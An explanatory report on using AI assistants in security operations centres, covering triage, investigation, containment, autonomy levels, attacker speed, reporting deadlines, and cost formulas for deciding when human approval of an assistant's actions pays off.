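# AI Assistants in Cybersecurity Incident Response: Reliability Requirements and Human Supervision

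## How security incidents are handled and what AI assistants do in them

Incident response is the work of finding attacks on an organisation's computer systems, stopping them and repairing the damage. In most large organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) does this work. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others hire a firm that monitors many customers at once. Since about 2023, these teams have been using AI assistants built on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Assistants explain evidence, sort warnings, draft response plans and write reports, and a few can cut off accounts and machines. Whether a SOC should let an assistant do any of these jobs depends on how often it makes mistakes at that job and whether a person catches them in time.

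### People and tools

A SOC works mainly from logs. Almost every login, file access and network connection leaves a record somewhere, and a security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these records in one place for analysts to search. Endpoint tools run on each laptop and server, record what programs do there, and can isolate the machine from the network on command. Both raise alerts when activity looks suspicious, either because it matches a hand-written rule (such as fifty failed logins in a minute) or because it departs from a statistical model of what is normal. The tools then group related activity into cases for people to review. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), a study of Microsoft's security assistant, follows the industry habit of calling each case an "incident", although some turn out to be harmless.

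Many SOCs receive more alerts than their staff can read. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the training institute SANS, reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day. Two-thirds of the teams in a 2025 SANS survey could not keep pace, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Salesforce, a very large software company, built its alert-sorting agent when its analysts faced only several hundred alerts a day. The difference probably reflects how much each company filters out before a person sees anything. Slack, the messaging company that published *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, takes in billions of raw events a day.

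Analysts divide the work by experience. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes three tiers. Tier 1 analysts, often juniors, triage each alert, deciding whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it to Tier 2 analysts, who investigate further. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for attackers that no alert has detected.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe triage from their work as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. For each alert, they had to claim it, read its network addresses and timestamps, look those up in reputation databases and internal records, write down the findings, and then make a decision. Analysts often decided using rules of thumb that they had learned on the job and never written down. Organisations put their written procedures in playbooks, each of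 which sets out the steps for one type of incident.

### The response cycle

The standard American account of incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons informed the next round of preparation. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), dropped this cycle. It explains that incidents used to be rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to learn from an attack is too late.

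The new model has six functions. Govern covers policy, Identify covers knowledge of the organisation's risks, and Protect covers safeguards. These three run all the time and only prepare for a response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from any function can change any other at any time.

Detect ends when someone declares an incident, which NIST defines as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. During Respond, the team confirms and ranks the incident, works out what happened and why, tells the people who need to know, and stops the damage. These tasks overlap in practice. Containment stops an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind. Recover returns systems to normal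 and ends with a written report on the incident and its lessons.

Revision 3 contains no technical instructions for any of this because Nelson and colleagues judge that the details change too fast for a fixed document. They do expect an organisation's policy to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that senior leaders may keep the largest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves. The policy needs to cover an assistant that can disable accounts, just as it covers employees.

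### One incident from alert to recovery

In an invented case, a payroll clerk at an engineering firm follows a link in an email on a Tuesday afternoon, types a password into a fake sign-in page and approves the login prompt on a phone. This gives the attacker a working session, which they use to register a second phone so that future prompts will go to them. The attacker does nothing more until 2 a.m. on Wednesday, then signs in from an address abroad, opens the file server that holds payroll records and customer contracts, and begins copying the files.

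At 02:06 a SIEM rule fires because a login from a new country outside working hours was followed by an unusual number of file reads. An assistant adds little at this stage, since a simple rule processes millions of log lines faster and more cheaply than a language model. It could have helped an engineer draft the rule weeks earlier.

The alert goes to the Tier 1 analyst on the night shift. A clerk working while on holiday might well trigger the same rule, so the analyst needs to know whether this clerk is travelling, whether the account has ever opened those folders at night, and whether the foreign IP address has a bad reputation. The answers are in different systems, and an assistant could gather them on one page and recommend dismissing or escalating the alert.

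The analyst escalates to the Tier 2 analyst on call, who declares an incident and ranks it against other open incidents. NIST tells teams not to handle incidents in order of arrival. This one goes near the top because it involves payroll data. An assistant could fill in the record at this stage (account takeover, sensitive server, copying still in progress) and suggest a priority.

The next step is to find out how far the attacker got. An assistant with access to the logs could trace every system the account accessed, arrange the events in a timeline, find the email that started the attack and list the eleven other employees who received it. It could also find the second phone or miss it. In many firms, someone who controls a registered phone can use it to reset the password, so changing the password alone would not keep the attacker out.

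Containment should begin before the investigation is complete. Disabling the clerk's account and ending its open sessions would stop the copying and disrupt little while the clerk is asleep. Disconnecting the file server from the network would stop it more reliably, but the payroll run that starts at 6 a.m. needs that server. An assistant could present both options with their drawbacks and prepare the commands, or run them if the firm allows it. Teams sometimes have reason to delay containment. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that steer an attacker into a closed-off environment to gather evidence, but warn that the delay can be dangerous.

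Once the attacker is out, the team removes the second phone, resets the password, deletes the phishing email from the other mailboxes and checks whether any of the eleven recipients also gave away a password. An assistant could draft the checklist and check each item against the evidence. Over the following days, the team checks the server's files against clean backups, returns the account to the clerk and monitors the server and account for signs that the attacker has returned. The firm's lawyers work out whom the firm must notify, since payroll records are personal data. An assistant could draft the notices and the final report from the record of what everyone did that night.

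### Scripts and agents

Some of this work needs no language model. For years, SOCs have run playbooks automatically with software usually called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). For the 2 a.m. alert, a script might look up the foreign address, open a ticket and page the analyst on call. Elastic, a company that sells security software, describes such automation as a fixed sequence of actions that suits repetitive, well-defined tasks but handles nuance poorly. The fixed sequence is also a major advantage, because a script that does the same thing every time can be tested in advance, so an engineer knows what it will do.

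An agent is an assistant that chooses and calls tools, such as log searches, over several steps. It receives the alert and some standing instructions, picks a search, reads the result, picks the next search in light of it, and carries on until it has enough to write a report. Banstola and colleagues print a trace from their own agent, which ran on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The alert said that a machine inside the university had contacted an outside server whose traffic matched a known backdoor. The agent:

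1. searched the SIEM for traffic between the two addresses;
2. looked up the server's domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security products, and found that 17 of 95 flagged it;
3. searched a different log system to find the internal address behind the one in the alert;
4. used that internal address to find the device;
5. used the device's name to find its owner;
6. wrote a report concluding that the machine was probably compromised, and recommending that the SOC isolate it and block the server.

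The agent's instructions described how the SOC usually works, but nobody had scripted that order of steps for that alert. Several searches depended on a value from an earlier one, and a fixed script tends to break at such points when a log is missing or an address turns out to be shared. However, nobody can list the agent's steps beforehand, and its conclusions need checking. The report in the trace called the domain a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, which is a strong word when only 17 of 95 verdicts were against the domain and none were against the server's IP address.

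### Four levels of authority

An assistant's design does not determine how much it is allowed to do. An agent that plans twenty searches may have no permission to change anything, while a ten-line script may be allowed to lock accounts all night. An assistant can have one of four levels of authority.

| Level | What the assistant may do | In the 2 a.m. incident |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | Search records and explain them, without recommending or changing anything | Lists the files the clerk's account has opened since 2 a.m. |
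| Propose | Recommend a verdict or an action, which a person then carries out | Recommends disabling the account; the analyst does it |
| Act after approval | Carry out a prepared action once an authorised person agrees | Disables the account when the analyst presses "approve" |
| Act and report afterwards | Carry out an action alone and tell the team | Disables the account at 02:07 and leaves the analyst a note |

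The level of autonomy is set for each action, so one assistant can have several levels. The engineering firm might let it disable a clerk's account without approval, require approval to disable a director's, and let it only propose disconnecting the file server. Dismissing an alert is also an action. It changes no machine, but if the alert pointed to a real attack and nobody looks at it again, the result is the same as if the alert had never been raised.

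"Propose" and "act after approval" look alike on a screen, but the analyst carries out the action only under "propose". An analyst who disables an account by hand has to open the account page, and may notice there that it belongs to someone else. An approval gate stops an action from running until an authorised person agrees, and that person's click may be the only check. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a test in which analysts in a simulated SOC worked with an assistant in Slack and could approve its output, escalate it or send back comments.

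Reading and summarising is the safest level, but a person who acts on a summary can miss whatever it leaves out. For example, if the summary omits the second phone, the analyst will probably leave that phone registered.

Antivirus programs were quarantining files without asking, and reporting it afterwards, long before language models existed. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, including moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and recommend that human responders keep the ability to choose and perform containment themselves. They wrote this advice with predictable tools in mind, such as antivirus software and operating-system features. They do not mention language models when discussing automated containment, and their advice does not settle how far an AI agent should be free to contain incidents without asking.

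### What security teams use assistants for

Vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs, according to *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The most detailed record of what analysts do with a language model, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), shows more modest use. It analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire runs security monitoring for other organisations. The analysts had volunteered, and more than half held the most junior full analyst grade.

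The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned computer commands. An analyst would paste in a line found on a customer's machine and ask what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often in words as plain as "make this better", and 11% dealt with code and scripts. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Three-quarters of the exchanges with more than one query had only two or three. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first summer to over thirty in early 2024. It varied widely among the 45 analysts, with one sending about 600 queries and 34 counting as light users.

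Singh and colleagues read the 4% as a sign that analysts want evidence from a model and prefer to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the study's conditions also discouraged analysts from asking for decisions. GPT-4 had no connection to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. Without the surrounding logs, it is hard for a model to determine whether an alert is real, so analysts had little reason to ask. The study also did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether the work went faster. Analysts used GPT-4 in a chat window separate from their other tools, and the model is now several generations old. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data.

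A newer and broader study, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers, security chiefs and red teamers (staff who attack their own organisation to test it). Together they named 15 uses for language models, which the researchers sorted into six categories.

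| Category | Examples of uses | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing scripts; drafting detection rules | In use; draft rules sometimes mixed up products |
| Incident detection | Spotting anomalies in logs; recognising phishing | One SOC built a phishing tool and liked it; anomaly detection remained an idea |
| Incident analysis | Triage; malware analysis; turning plain questions into log searches | Searches in use, with uneven quality; most wanted help with triage, not automation |
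| Incident response | Planning; carrying out actions; writing reports | Reports in production; opinion split on actions |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | In use, with modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Digesting threat intelligence; explaining unfamiliar logs; training new staff | In use and widely valued |

Most of the practitioners refused to let AI make the core security decisions of what counts as an alarm and how to assess an incident. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. Others objected that a model lacks knowledge of the organisation. One manager's model repeatedly flagged the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers in the early hours look like theft without information about the backups. Practitioners welcomed help with response plans, provided that a person kept final responsibility.

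One analyst thought it too risky to let AI assistants carry out actions automatically. Another thought delay was riskier, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already partly settled the question, and runs a language-model application that triages "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The engineering firm's 2 a.m. alert is similar.

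Almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance as a greater concern than invented facts, bias or data leaks. They feared that a tired analyst would accept a model's wrong dismissal of a real attack and let it through. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output themselves. Nearly all recommended letting the model search the organisation's own documents before it answers as a safeguard, but only one reported doing so.

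These are opinions from people who volunteered to discuss language models, most of them in Western Europe, and Thurner and colleagues tested none of the claims. The judgements about what models cannot do will become outdated first. The complaint about missing context is better supported. Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from the agents in its own SOC recently rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The company gave the agents the guide that accompanies each detection rule, data on user risk from the personnel system, and the reasons analysts had recorded for closing similar cases in the previous 30 days. Fixed queries close the obvious false positives before any agent runs, and Elastic says an investigation now takes under 3 minutes, down from 30. Analysts now clear most alerts with a single click. However, Elastic sells the software, and a single figure for correctness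 combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences.

Databricks, a data company that also sells the platform it describes, has gone further by automating the triage of all its low-severity alerts. It uses seventeen agents, each tuned to one source of alerts, and reports saving more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days. That is about a month's work for forty full-time analysts. Few companies would have assigned forty people to low-severity alerts, so many of those hours probably represent work that nobody would otherwise have done.

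## How much time responders have and how reliable an assistant must be

An attacker keeps working while a security operations center (SOC) waits for a person to check an assistant's answer. The delay can allow more damage than the check prevents, but without a check every mistake takes effect. To decide when to require one, a SOC needs to know how fast attackers move and how often its assistant is wrong.

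### How fast attackers spread

The most quoted measure of speed is breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access to one system and their move onto another. Before breakout, a SOC can be nearly finished once it isolates one machine, but afterwards it has to find every machine the attacker reached. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint tools, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. It describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) covers another of the company's cases, in which the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

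Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measures how long intruders take to get data out of a network. The fastest quarter of intrusions did so in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to the company announcement in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The other three-quarters were slower, so 72 minutes is a bad case rather than a typical one. Unit 42 drew on more than 750 major cases between October 2024 and September 2025.

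Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, often a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives the median time from break-in to hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so a 22-second hand-off doesn't mean that the second group is at the keyboard by then. Mandiant saw hand-offs in only 9% of its 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

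The hand-off figure still matters for triage. An alert about routine malware may be the only warning before a ransomware gang starts work, and Kutscher advises SOCs to treat such alerts as urgent. SOCs are also most willing to give low-severity alerts like these to an assistant, as Databricks has done with all of its low-severity alerts.

Many other intrusions are slow. The median dwell time Mandiant reported, meaning how long an attacker is inside before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage, and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. A ten-minute wait for approval rarely matters in an intrusion that has already lasted four months. Responders to these slow intrusions need an assistant that notices weak traces.

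All three companies sell faster response, and they mostly see attacks on their own customers or on organisations that called for help. Palo Alto Networks attributes the speed-up largely to AI, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames most of them on ordinary human and system failures. The fall in hand-off time fits Mandiant's view, since criminals could hand off access faster without AI by installing each other's malware in advance.

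### What newer models can do to a network

Those figures describe attacks from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have improved greatly since. In November 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for attackers to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time.

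GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

The criminals' 29-minute breakout is one hop, often inside a poorly defended network, while the models had to find their own way through a hardened network and compromise it. The models' longer times therefore do not show that AI attackers are slower than criminals. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models also had some advantages. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version, and a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network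 had automated defences but no SOC, so nobody knows how many alerts the models would have raised, or how early a team would have stopped them.

The price may matter more to a SOC than the time. At $168 an attempt, someone with such a model without safeguards could attack a hundred companies for less than $17,000, including at night and over weekends. More of the alerts that reach a SOC would then come from real attacks, which would change how many mistakes it can tolerate from an assistant, as calculated below.

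### Legal deadlines

Regulators give organisations far more time to report an incident than attackers give them to contain it. Four sets of rules matter for many large organisations in Europe and the United States. In the EU, NIS2 is the general cybersecurity directive and DORA is the regulation for the financial sector. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets rules for listed companies, and a law called CIRCIA covers critical infrastructure such as power and water. The EU deadlines below come from the rules as adopted.

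| Rule | First report due | What starts the clock | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| DORA | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major | Update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the update |
| SEC, Form 8-K | 4 business days | Deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors | Amendments as facts emerge |
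| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred; making the payment | Updates as facts emerge |

CIRCIA's final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

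Industry groups want to abolish the SEC's four-day reporting deadline. The SEC has been collecting responses to a petition for its repeal and publishes them as *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from a group of trade associations, asks the SEC to drop a related rule that requires companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. According to LexBlog, the associations object to the four-day deadline because companies must report publicly while an attack is still going on, which takes people away from the response and may alert the attacker. The associations have an interest in repeal because they represent companies bound by the deadline, but their claim that reporting takes people away from the response is plausible, and it is a good argument for letting an assistant draft the notice.

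A SOC can meet all of these deadlines and still have a person review each draft. If the engineering firm in the 2 a.m. example fell under NIS2 and declared a significant incident at 02:30 on Wednesday, its first notice would be due by 02:30 on Thursday, which leaves time for a lawyer to read a one-page draft.

An assistant could, however, make it unclear when the reporting deadline starts to run. If it concludes at 02:07 on Wednesday that someone has stolen payroll data, but nobody reads its note until Monday, a regulator may ask on which of those days the firm became aware of the theft. Firms would do well to settle this with their lawyers before they let an assistant work unattended.

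### Measuring errors

A triage assistant can make two kinds of mistake. It can dismiss a real attack, or it can escalate something harmless. Four measures describe these mistakes, and they differ in what they divide by:

- The **false-negative rate** is the number of attacks dismissed divided by all attacks.
- The **false-positive rate** is the number of harmless alerts escalated divided by all harmless alerts.
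- **Precision** is the number of attacks escalated divided by everything escalated.
- **Negative predictive value** is the number of harmless alerts dismissed divided by everything dismissed.

The first two measures describe the assistant's performance on attacks and on harmless alerts separately, so they need not change when attacks become rarer. Precision and negative predictive value depend heavily on the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks. A SOC can be badly misled if it assumes that the values from a test will hold for its own alerts.

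Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that the best of five common agent designs missed 40.4% of attack alerts in a test where 18% of alerts came from attacks. Suppose an assistant misses the same share of attack alerts, escalates 1% of harmless alerts, and works in two SOCs with different base rates of attack alerts.

| Per 100,000 alerts | 18% are attacks | 0.1% are attacks |
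|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 18,000 | 100 |
| Attack alerts dismissed | 7,272 | 40 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 820 | 999 |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 99.96% |
| Negative predictive value if it dismissed everything | 82% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 93% | 6% |

In the second SOC, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.96% of the assistant's dismissals are correct, even though the assistant misses four in ten attack alerts, as it does in the first SOC. A program that dismissed every alert would be correct 99.9% of the time.

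Overall accuracy has the same defect. Elastic's agents reach the correct verdict on 92% of the alerts they handle. If fewer than 8% of those alerts come from attacks, a program that dismissed every alert would be more accurate, although it would find no attacks.

Precision falls as attacks become rarer. When 18% of alerts are attacks, nearly everything this assistant escalates is a real attack. When only 0.1% are, analysts would open about 17 false alarms for each real attack, even though the assistant wrongly escalates only one harmless alert in a hundred. Analysts who see that many false alarms may well start to skim the alerts.

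Real base rates are probably closer to the second SOC's, and sometimes far lower. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is roughly one notification per 140,000 leads. This ratio isn't a true base rate, because a lead is a rawer signal than an alert and one notification may cover many leads, but it suggests that a test in which 18% of alerts are attacks is very different from ordinary work.

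A low base rate also makes missed attacks hard to find. In the second SOC, about one dismissed alert in 2,450 is an attack. An analyst who rechecked 100 dismissed alerts a week would find a missed attack roughly every six months, and until then might reasonably conclude that the assistant was doing well.

### How many missed attacks are too many

The tolerable false-negative rate depends on the cost of having an analyst check an alert, R, and the damage the SOC avoids by catching an attack, M. A check is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is greater than R/M. If a check costs $50 and catching an attack saves $500,000, the threshold is one in 10,000.

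The assistant's dismissals in the second SOC easily fail this test because one in 2,450 is an attack, so rechecking all of them would be worth the cost. Dismissals are safe to leave unchecked only if the false-negative rate is below roughly R(1 − b)/(Mb), where b is the base rate. With these costs, the limit is about 10% when 0.1% of alerts are attacks and about 0.05% when 18% are. If cheap AI attacks raise the base rate, an assistant that was reliable enough last year may no longer be, even if its performance hasn't changed.

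This calculation is too strict in one respect. A real attack usually sets off several alerts, and the SOC may need to catch only one. If an attack set off five alerts and the assistant's mistakes were independent, it would miss all five only about 1% of the time. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because an assistant without access to a particular log will misjudge every alert that depends on it. The chance of missing all five is therefore between 1% and 40%, and only tests on whole attacks can narrow that range.

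The calculation also assumes that a SOC has time to check every alert worth checking. At 3,000 alerts a day and 20 minutes each, analysts would need 1,000 hours a day, and in practice many alerts go unread. An assistant that misses 40% of attacks is an improvement if it works only on alerts that nobody would have opened, because it finds the other 60%. The same assistant could do serious harm if it replaced a competent analyst who was reading the alerts. A SOC should therefore work out which alerts go unread before it sets a target for the assistant.

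### When approval costs more than it saves

Containment involves a different choice. An assistant proposes to isolate a machine, and the SOC has to decide whether the assistant should wait for a person to agree. Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the machine really is compromised.
- D is the cost of isolating a clean machine.
- c is the share of wrong isolations that a reviewer would stop.
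- L is the added loss from waiting when the machine is compromised.

Without approval, the assistant isolates a clean machine with probability 1 − p, so wrong isolations cost (1 − p)D on average. A reviewer prevents a share c of that, which saves c(1 − p)D. The wait does harm only if the machine is compromised, so it costs pL on average. The SOC should skip approval if

pL > c(1 − p)D.

The break-even value of L is therefore c(1 − p)D/p. The break-even values below assume that a reviewer catches half of the wrong isolations (c = 0.5).

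| Probability of compromise (p) | Laptop outage costing $20,000 | Server outage costing $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $1,100 | $56,000 |
| 99% | $100 | $5,100 |

If the assistant is right nine times in ten, approval for a laptop is worthwhile only if the wait adds less than about $1,100 in expected damage. For the server, the limit is about $56,000.

Breakout time helps to convert these sums into time limits for the reviewer. Suppose that an attacker who reaches a second machine does $100,000 of extra damage, and that this is equally likely to happen in any minute and takes 29 minutes on average. At p = 0.9, requiring approval to isolate the laptop saves money only if the reviewer answers within about 19 seconds. For the server, the limit is about 24 minutes. Few analysts can read the evidence in 19 seconds, so a SOC with these costs should either let the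 assistant isolate laptops by itself or accept that requiring approval for them loses money overall. The limits include time spent in a queue, which could use up most of the 24 minutes on a busy night.

These are rough figures. Real attackers don't move at random, and the 29-minute average covers only intrusions in which the attacker broke out. An attacker on an important server may also do much more than $100,000 of damage in the first minute.

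The cost of a wrong action also depends on when it is taken. Disabling the payroll clerk's account at 2 a.m. might cost $200 for a help desk call in the morning, which gives a break-even loss of $11. Disconnecting the payroll server four hours before the payroll run could cost far more than disconnecting it the day after.

#### Reviewers who refuse correct actions

So far the reviewer makes only one kind of mistake, which is to let a wrong isolation through. Reviewers can also refuse a correct one, perhaps because the evidence is confusing or the machine belongs to a director. Let r be the share of correct isolations that the reviewer refuses, and F the loss that follows each refusal. The SOC should then skip approval if

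p[(1 − r)L + rF] > c(1 − p)D.

For the laptop at p = 0.9, the reviewer saves an average of $1,000 per proposal by catching mistaken isolations. If refusing a correct isolation lets the attacker do $100,000 of damage, a reviewer who refuses 5% of correct isolations costs an average of $4,500 per proposal. Requiring approval then loses money even if the reviewer answers instantly. It can save money only if the reviewer refuses fewer than about one in 90 correct isolations.

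The server leaves more room for error because catching wrong actions there is worth $50,000 per proposal. If reviewers again block 5% of correct actions, at a loss of $100,000 each, the break-even cost of waiting falls only from about $56,000 to $53,000. If each blocked action costs $1 million, it falls to less than $6,000. A SOC that wants to use approval gates should therefore measure how often its reviewers block correct actions, as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

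#### Limits of the formula

The probability p has to come from the SOC's own alerts. If the triage assistant in the earlier table isolated a $20,000 laptop each time it escalated an alert, p would be its precision. The break-even loss would be under $800 if 18% of alerts were attacks, and about $168,000 if 0.1% were. A company that tested the assistant on alerts with the 18% rate would stop requiring human approval. If only 0.1% of its own alerts were attacks, the assistant might then isolate 17 clean laptops for each compromised one.

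The formula also treats each machine separately. If a faulty detection rule leads the assistant to isolate 500 clean laptops in ten minutes, the cost at $20,000 each is $10 million. A reviewer who saw the first few proposals would probably notice the pattern and stop the rest, so approval is worth much more in this case than in the single-machine calculation. Attackers could also trigger isolations on purpose to shut a business down, so a SOC can't assume p will stay at 90% once attackers know how its assistant behaves.

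### What each task requires

No single reliability figure suits every task. The most damaging mistake differs between them, and so does the time available to catch it.

| Task | Error to limit first | Time available | What to do when data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Dismissed attacks | Minutes | Escalate |
| Investigation | Overlooked machines, accounts and ways back in | Minutes for first findings, days for the full account | List the gap in the report |
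| Containment | Wrong actions where an outage is expensive; delay where it is cheap | Seconds to minutes | Ask a person, or take a cheap step that is easy to undo |
| Response planning | Missing steps and steps in the wrong order | Minutes to hours | Mark the steps that rest on a guess |
| Legal notices | False or unsupported statements | Hours to days | State what is unknown and update it later |

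A SOC has to set its limits on missed attacks and wrong actions together, because an assistant can reduce either one by making the other worse. For example, it could miss no attacks by escalating every alert. If analysts can investigate only 200 of the 3,000 alerts that arrive each day, a usable requirement would cap the false-negative rate when the assistant escalates no more than 200. For containment, the limit on wrong actions should vary with the machine, because wrongly isolating the server costs 50 times as much as wrongly isolating the laptop.

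**Calibration.** An assistant is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The approval formula depends on good calibration. If the assistant reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the break-even loss for the laptop is about $4,300, but a SOC that trusts the assistant will use $1,100.

An assistant's calibration can fail when the share of alerts that are attacks changes, even if it interprets the evidence equally well everywhere. Suppose that some evidence justifies 90% confidence in an attack where 18% of alerts are attacks. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the same evidence justifies only about 4% confidence where 0.1% of alerts are attacks. An assistant tuned on a test with a high share of attacks will therefore be far too ready to act in an ordinary SOC unless someone adjusts it. Good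 calibration isn't enough, either. An assistant that gave every alert a 0.1% chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated where 0.1% of alerts are attacks, but it couldn't help responders tell attacks from false alarms.

An agent may run different searches and reach a different verdict when it handles the same alert again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it isolates the wrong machine in one run out of fifty, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the error. Each test case therefore needs several runs, and for containment the SOC should pay attention to the worst run.

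Running the assistant several times could also reduce errors in use. If it ran three times and escalated whenever any run did, a 40.4% false-negative rate would fall to about 7%, while false escalations would rise from 1% to about 3%. This works only if the runs make different mistakes. If all three fail to check the same log, they will give the same wrong answer, so a tester needs to find out whether errors repeat across runs.

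Response time runs from the attacker's entry to the completed action. It includes the delay before the alert, the assistant's searches, any wait for approval, and the endpoint tool's execution of the command. An investigation at Elastic used to take 30 minutes, and its agents now need roughly 3. If attackers broke out at random times, averaging 29 minutes after entry, about 64% would have spread within 30 minutes and about 10% within 3. Neither investigation would be quick enough to stop the 27-second breakout. For attacks that fast, a SOC needs fixed rules that act immediately, or a network that prevents the attacker from reaching other machines.

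**Behaviour when data are missing.** A search can return nothing because nothing happened, because the log is missing, or because the assistant searched for the wrong thing. The assistant has to tell these cases apart. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to dismiss attack alerts when their searches returned no records. In triage, a failed or empty search shouldn't count as evidence that the activity was harmless unless the assistant has confirmed that the relevant log exists and covers the right machine and period.

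An assistant investigating an intrusion needs to report the date on which the logs begin, so that nobody mistakes the first recorded event for the start of the attack. This is especially important for old intrusions. Kutscher describes attackers who hid a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network devices that can't run ordinary endpoint tools, and stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so an assistant looking for the original break-in would find no trace of it in them.

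## Triage: deciding which alerts to dismiss

A triage assistant receives one alert, decides what to look up, and returns a verdict, dismiss or escalate, with its reasons. Tsegai and colleagues show part of a run that began with an alert about a successful login to a mail server. The alert record listed the account (rebecca.blake), the internal address the login came from, and a severity of 3 out of 15. The agent retrieved the account's recent activity from the SIEM and found seven successful logins from that address within three minutes. It proposed escalating the alert, with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them and nothing in the records pointed to a harmless explanation.

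The alert was harmless. The agent had found the right records but misread them. Mail programs often reconnect several times in a few minutes, and the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network.

### Why a wrong dismissal costs more

An analyst who opened this alert would probably have closed it within minutes, so the mistake did little harm. Dismissing a real attack can do serious harm. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in their paper on *REFINE*, a triage system from the Chinese internet company Baidu, point out that a harmless alert left open merely stays in the analysts' queue, while a dismissed attack may leave an intruder active with nobody investigating.

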